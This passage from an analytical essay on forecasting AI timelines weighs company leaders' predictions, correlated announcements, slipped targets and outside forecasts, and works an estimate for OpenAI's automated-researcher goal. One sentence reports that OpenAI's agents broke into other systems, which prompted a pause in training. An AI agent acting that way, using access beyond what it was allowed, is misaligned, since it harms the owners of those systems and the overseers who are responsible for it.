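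Fusion companies also pass this test. They employ more than 16,000 people, according to Physics World, and TechSpot reports that Pacific Fusion recently broke ground on a test facility in New Mexico. But the technology is still unproven at commercial scale, even though the industry has raised $14.2 billion since 2021 (Marshall, 2026, *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*).

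The tests point most clearly to investors as the cause of the simultaneous announcements in fusion, and to rivals as the cause in software. The announcements about driverless cars and quantum computing seem to reflect both real progress and competition. For the AI results, a shared advance best explains why several companies succeeded, while competition better explains why some of them announced on nearly the same day.

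### How AI differs

AI companies develop their products much faster than the hardware companies. IBM's roadmap has about one major processor a year, and a fusion company may spend several years building one experimental machine. OpenAI and Anthropic each released models on nine or ten days in a year. A forecaster can therefore build a record of an AI company's short-term claims within a year or two, but that record goes out of date faster because the systems and methods keep changing.

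Outsiders can test a released AI model within days, but testing the safety of driverless cars, which also use AI, takes far longer. Quick testing works best for tasks with clear answers, such as mathematics problems, and outsiders cannot do it with models that a company has not released.

The third difference is that AI systems help build their successors. OpenAI's agents already do much of its researchers' routine work, whereas a fusion reactor does not design the next one. If this help keeps speeding up research, a forecast that underestimates the work will be off by less.

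For example, suppose an AI project needs four more years of work at today's speed, but the speed of research doubles every year. The project will finish in about 1.9 years. If it actually needs eight years of work at today's speed, twice what the company estimated, it will take about 2.7 years and finish less than ten months late. At a constant speed, the same mistake would make it four years late.

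However, a date that depends on this acceleration will be badly wrong if the acceleration does not happen. A company that promised the first project in 1.9 years would take four years, even if it had estimated the work perfectly. If several AI companies base their dates on the same expected acceleration, those dates could all be wrong for the same reason.

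## How much weight an AI forecaster should give company statements

AI forecasters disagree about how much weight to give the dates that company leaders predict. Some ignore the dates because the leaders have so much to gain from optimism, while others trust them because the leaders have seen models that the public has not. A third group pays little attention to promises and extends measured trends instead. The choice can change a forecast substantially. In the earlier example, five announcements raised a 20% chance to between 27% and 65%, depending on how independent they were, while a forecaster who ignored them would have stayed at 20%.

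### Leaders with something to sell

The main argument for ignoring the leaders is that most of them would name an early date whether or not AGI was close. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and a company that expected to need another 20 years would probably find fewer buyers. Sincere predictions can also be unreliable. The carmakers kept none of their nine promises on time, although many had spent heavily on the technology.

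A forecaster who ignores company leaders completely is assuming that they would be just as likely to name an early date if AGI were far away. That is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's record, because he lengthened his estimate in 2025 and shortened it in 2026, while Google paid for his work throughout.

Leaders also say things that seem to go against their companies' interests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. Such a warning can also serve as advertising, since it implies that the product is powerful. Amodei acknowledged that critics had accused Anthropic of hype, and of supporting regulation to shape the rules in its favor.

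The leaders' incentives are a good reason to use a likelihood ratio close to 1. They don't justify using exactly 1.

### What insiders can see

Amodei's essay also contains useful inside knowledge. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Outsiders' main evidence for this was Claude Fable 5.2's score on Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's pretraining figures, which they got only in November. Someone who believed Amodei would have learned about a possible acceleration two months earlier.

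Employees have also spoken up. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that these companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research." The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development, a request that would not obviously raise a company's share price.

It is harder to tell whether insiders know more about the distant future. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the views of Anthropic's staff with those of American adults:

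| Question | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 other adults, and the two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do. They disagreed mainly about the future.

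Anthropic's staff may be right, since they save more time with AI and some work with unreleased models. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to take a job at an AI company, just as people who expect fusion soon are more likely to found a fusion company. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it compares the staff with the general public instead of with outside experts.

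In a simple model, a company's inside view quickly loses value as the forecast horizon grows. Suppose a company sees its new models six months before outsiders do, and AI progress varies unpredictably from month to month. The variance of a forecast's error then grows in proportion to the horizon. For a one-year forecast, the company already knows what happens in half of that time, so its error has half the variance of an outsider's. For an eight-year forecast, the six-month lead removes only a sixteenth of the variance, making the company's typical error only about 3% smaller.

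Leaders' statements therefore deserve the most attention when they describe what an existing model can do, especially if outsiders will soon be able to test it. Leaders still have an advantage over outsiders in predicting what next year's models will do, but they know little more than an informed outsider about what AI will do in 2034.

### Trends and their limits

Measured trends avoid the problem of motives because no one sets them to please investors. Outsiders can also check whether a trend held. Epoch AI's index rose steadily through the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad results, which had looked like a sudden leap.

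Still, someone who extends a trend has to choose which measure to follow and decide, without help from the trend, what score would count as AGI. Paul Christiano's bets on driverless cars went wrong partly because he underestimated the gap between a system that scores well and one that people can use.

Trends can also change speed. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked a panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened, the best AI system could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) forecast 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos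 model could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Forecasters who rely on trends also depend on what companies choose to disclose. For example, they can use OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss only because the company published it.

It makes sense to start with the measured trend and then adjust it for what company leaders say. The adjustment should be larger when they describe the present and when their knowledge comes from separate sources.

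### How many reports a cluster is worth

Five leaders who share assumptions provide less information than five who don't. A forecaster can measure this with the effective number of reports, which is the number of independent reports that would carry as much information as the correlated ones.

Suppose *n* companies each estimate when a technology will arrive. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two companies have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors includes *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

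σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

If the errors were independent, the average of *m* estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of reports:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For five companies with a correlation of 0.8, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2.

A correlation of 0.8 could arise if all the companies made the same mistake about how hard the problem is, with a standard deviation of four years, and each also made its own mistake, with a standard deviation of two years. The shared mistake would account for 16 of the 20 units of variance, which is 80%. A single company's date would then have a standard deviation of about 4.5 years. Averaging five companies' dates would reduce this only to 4.1 years, because the shared mistake would remain.

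To update a probability, the forecaster raises the likelihood ratio of one statement to the power *m* and multiplies the prior odds by the result. With a ratio of 1.5 and *m* = 1.19, the combined ratio is about 1.62. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25, so the new odds are about 0.405, or a probability of about 29%.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number, five statements | Effective number, 20 statements | Probability after five statements |
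|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 27% |

If the errors in companies' forecasts have a correlation of ρ, their statements are worth at most 1/ρ independent opinions, however many companies speak. If the errors of the 1,386 employees had a correlation of only 0.1, their signatures would be worth fewer than ten independent opinions.

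The calculation assumes that all the statements are equally strong and every pair has the same correlation. Raising the ratio to the power *m* is exact if the evidence behind the statements is normally distributed, and a fairly good approximation for the yes-or-no announcements here. Suppose five companies act as one 80% of the time and decide separately the rest of the time. If each announces with probability 0.9 when the technology is near and 0.6 when it is not, all five announce about 84% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. The ratio is 1.7, which raises a probability from 20% to 30%.

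The correlation ρ in the formula is between the companies' errors, not the dates they name. Five perfectly informed companies would all name the same year without making any errors. Since a forecaster can't observe the errors in advance, choosing ρ takes judgment. The leading AI companies train their models in similar ways, hire one another's researchers and watch the same benchmarks, so a forecaster should not treat their statements as independent evidence merely because they compete.

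 Once ρ is above 0.5, its exact value hardly matters, because the answer stays between 27% and 33%.

A different kind of evidence is more informative than a statement from another company leader. With a correlation of 0.8, a sixth leader's statement would raise the 29% estimate by about a tenth of a percentage point, while one independent report of the same strength would raise it to 38%.

### From a target date to a range of dates

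A company gives a single target date, but a forecaster needs a probability for each year. The usual method is to collect similar past targets, measure how far they slipped, and assume the new one will slip similarly. Some of those past targets are still unmet, and a forecaster who leaves them out will be too optimistic, because they are often the worst cases. The forecaster should record each unmet target as a minimum delay, so one that is two years overdue counts as a delay of more than two years.

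In an invented example, a company made six promises. It met one on time, one a year late and one three years late. Of the three it has not met, one is two years overdue and two are four years overdue.

| Years after the promised date | Promises still being followed and unmet | Met at this point | Share still unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5/6 × 4/5 = 67% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 × 2/3 = 44% |

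The last row counts only three promises, because the one that is now two years overdue has not reached the three-year mark. This is the Kaplan–Meier method. If the company now names 2030, the forecaster should give it a 17% chance of delivering by then, 33% by 2031 and 56% by 2033. Someone who looked only at the three promises it eventually kept would expect delivery by 2033 at the latest.

Among the software products that Bayus, Jain and Rao studied, slippage had almost no relationship with lead time, so a target ten years away may not slip by twice as much as one five years away. A forecaster can calculate the range twice, first with delays in months and then with delays as a proportion of the promised wait. If the two ranges differ widely, the forecast should be less certain than either.

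### Anthropic's training delay

A company's actions can be better evidence than the dates it announces. On November 30, 2026, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said no incident had prompted it.

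A company that expected its next model to be harmless would have little reason to wait, so the delay suggests that Anthropic takes its own forecasts seriously. The strength of this evidence depends on how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have reached a normal gap between training runs. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the company if it were using the announcement as a cover. A third said that Anthropic had also moved many researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, which would be expensive in any case.

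*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, to estimate how much the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate is only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

OpenAI's experience also suggests that restrictions on one model can be less disruptive than they seem. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. OpenAI reports that the computing power going to these models fell by 59.2% in a week, but that other models took up about 85% of that reduction.

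Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Lifland thinks that if Anthropic kept up the wait as AI took over AI research, it would matter more than the six-week delay, because it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

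Anthropic's delay is a real but modest costly signal of what the company believes, and it is weaker evidence that the belief is true. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic privately expects a dangerous leap in AI within a year, and that Anthropic would delay training with probability 30% if it expected the leap and 15% if it did not. Seeing the delay should raise the forecaster's estimate that Anthropic expects a leap from 50% to 67%. If such leaps follow 40% of the time when the company expects one and 20% of the time when it does not, the estimated chance of a leap rises only from 30% to 33%.

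OpenAI's own two-week pause in July and August is weaker evidence about timing because it was a response to a past event. The company stopped some of its reinforcement learning after its agents had broken into other systems.

### What outside forecasters expect

Forecasters outside the companies disagree at least as much as the leaders do, partly because they are predicting different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
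|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median of 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median of 2047 |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | An intelligence explosion makes AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
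| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | The same | Over 50% |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow a government within a year, if nothing slows AI down | 1 in 3 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, perhaps in 2027 |

Under the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding standard, the system must be on sale, outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as they do. The panel also had to forecast when most of its members would agree that such a system existed, which could be some time after it appeared.

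The experts' median date of 2050 is easy to misquote because it applies only if AGI arrives this century. Their median chance of that was 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. On the same condition, they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, or about 20% overall.

The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results. By early May, AI had almost reached the panel's forecast for the end of 2026. Both facts suggest that the panel's later dates may be too cautious. But the panel could have been wrong about software tasks and still be right that some occupations will take decades.

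Those mathematical results did change some minds. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He then spent three months debating the question and watching AI improve in fields where computers can check the answers. He now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He also relied on evidence from METR, whose evaluators had spent three months inside Anthropic.

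Many readers disagreed. In Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), one objected that he used AI every day at work and saw no sign of recursive self-improvement. Patel agreed that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at ordinary jobs. His forecast depends on AI research being easier to automate than most other work.

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's views are closer than their dates suggest. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. But evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise Erdil's probability from 20% to 50%. Statements from five company leaders with highly correlated views, with a combined likelihood ratio of 1.6, would raise it only to about 29%.

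Christiano's forecast is notable because he had learned to give more weight to skeptics after losing bets on driverless cars. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes Christiano's forecast as part of an argument for pausing some AI research.

These forecasters aren't independent of one another either. Patel interviewed Christiano and hosted the debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo. He also wrote parts of his essay with Thomas Larsen, who wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others. They all follow much of the same evidence, including what the companies publish.

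Their forecasts also move in both directions. According to FutureSearch, which tracks individual forecasters, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. When a forecaster publishes each change, readers can see what prompted it, but few company leaders publish theirs.

### A worked estimate: OpenAI's AI researcher

OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a good test of these methods because it is specific, important and less than a year and a half away. In October 2025 Altman said "We think it is plausible" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). That is weaker than a promise, since a person can call an event plausible while giving it less than a 50% chance. By September 2026 OpenAI was more confident and wrote that it was making "strong progress" toward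 the goal.

The forecaster first has to decide what would count as achieving the researcher. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions, and OpenAI says it would work under human supervision. A reasonable test is whether outside evaluators with access to the system would agree, by the end of March 2028, that it can choose a worthwhile question and complete a project that would take a skilled researcher a month, without a person stepping in to save the project.

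#### The trend

In May 2026, METR measured the length of the tasks that AI can do with 80% success at 3.1 hours. A month of work is about 170 hours, which is 55 times as long, or 5.8 doublings. To reach a month by March 2028, the task length would have to double about every four months. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach only about 30 hours. Newer models can probably do longer tasks already, but METR's tasks are in software, and research also requires judgment about which questions are worth asking.

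OpenAI's own data suggest that this judgment is the agents' weak point. The company sorted its agents' work using an Epoch AI scheme that divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. The agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output.

#### The record

The most relevant past claims are the five in which a leader or company said that AI would do a certain kind of work by a certain date:

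| Claim | Promised wait | Delay by December 5, 2026 | Actual wait divided by promised wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a research intern | 11 months | None | 1 |
| Amodei: 90% of code, counting only Anthropic's | 6 months | Up to 4.5 months | Up to 1.75 |
| Altman: agents that change companies' output | 12 months | About 6 months | About 1.5 |
| Amodei: essentially all code | 12 months | More than 8 months | More than 1.7 |
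| Zuckerberg: a mid-level engineer | 12 months | More than 11 months | More than 1.9 |

The last claim is debatable, but it is marked unmet in this table because AI still does not do an engineer's whole job. On that reading, one of the five came true on time. Because five cases are very few, a forecaster might apply Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This gives 2/7, or 29%.

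Three of the five claims came true within about six months of their dates. That suggests a 60% chance that OpenAI will have its AI researcher by September 2028 if delays have a fixed length, or by January 2030 if they grow in proportion to the promised wait.

#### The estimate

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts provide a rough check. An AI system as good as a competent researcher should arrive before one that surpasses every human expert, so Erdil's forecast implies at least a 20% chance of the researcher-level system by the end of 2028, and Kokotajlo's implies at least 50%. Both the forecasts and the record of past claims already reflect the companies' statements, so multiplying by a likelihood ratio for OpenAI's announcement would count it twice.

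A reasonable forecast starts from the 29% and moves up, because OpenAI met its intern target on time and AI has recently been improving faster than the trend. It should move up only slightly, because agents still do so little of the planning.

| Date | Chance that OpenAI has an AI researcher by then |
|---|---|
| End of March 2028 | 35% |
| End of 2028 | 50% |
| End of 2029 | 65% |

The remaining 35% covers later dates and the possibility that it never happens. These numbers are judgments, and someone who trusts the software trend more could defend 50% for March 2028. The chance that OpenAI will announce success by then is higher, perhaps 55%, because it defined its first target and took the measurements itself.

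New rules could also slow the company down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. It suggests requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for that purpose. Lifland estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. In the table above, the probability rises by 15 percentage points in the nine months after March 2028, so a two-month delay would lower the 35% by about three points.

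Further announcements should change the estimate very little. If four more leaders said that AI researchers would arrive by March 2028, and their errors had a correlation of 0.8 with OpenAI's, the effective number of reports would rise from 1 to 1.2 and the probability from 35% to 37%. Suppose instead that outside evaluators watched an OpenAI system choose and complete several week-long research projects in 2027. If that result were four times as likely if OpenAI were going to meet its target as if it were not, the probability would rise from 35% to 68%.
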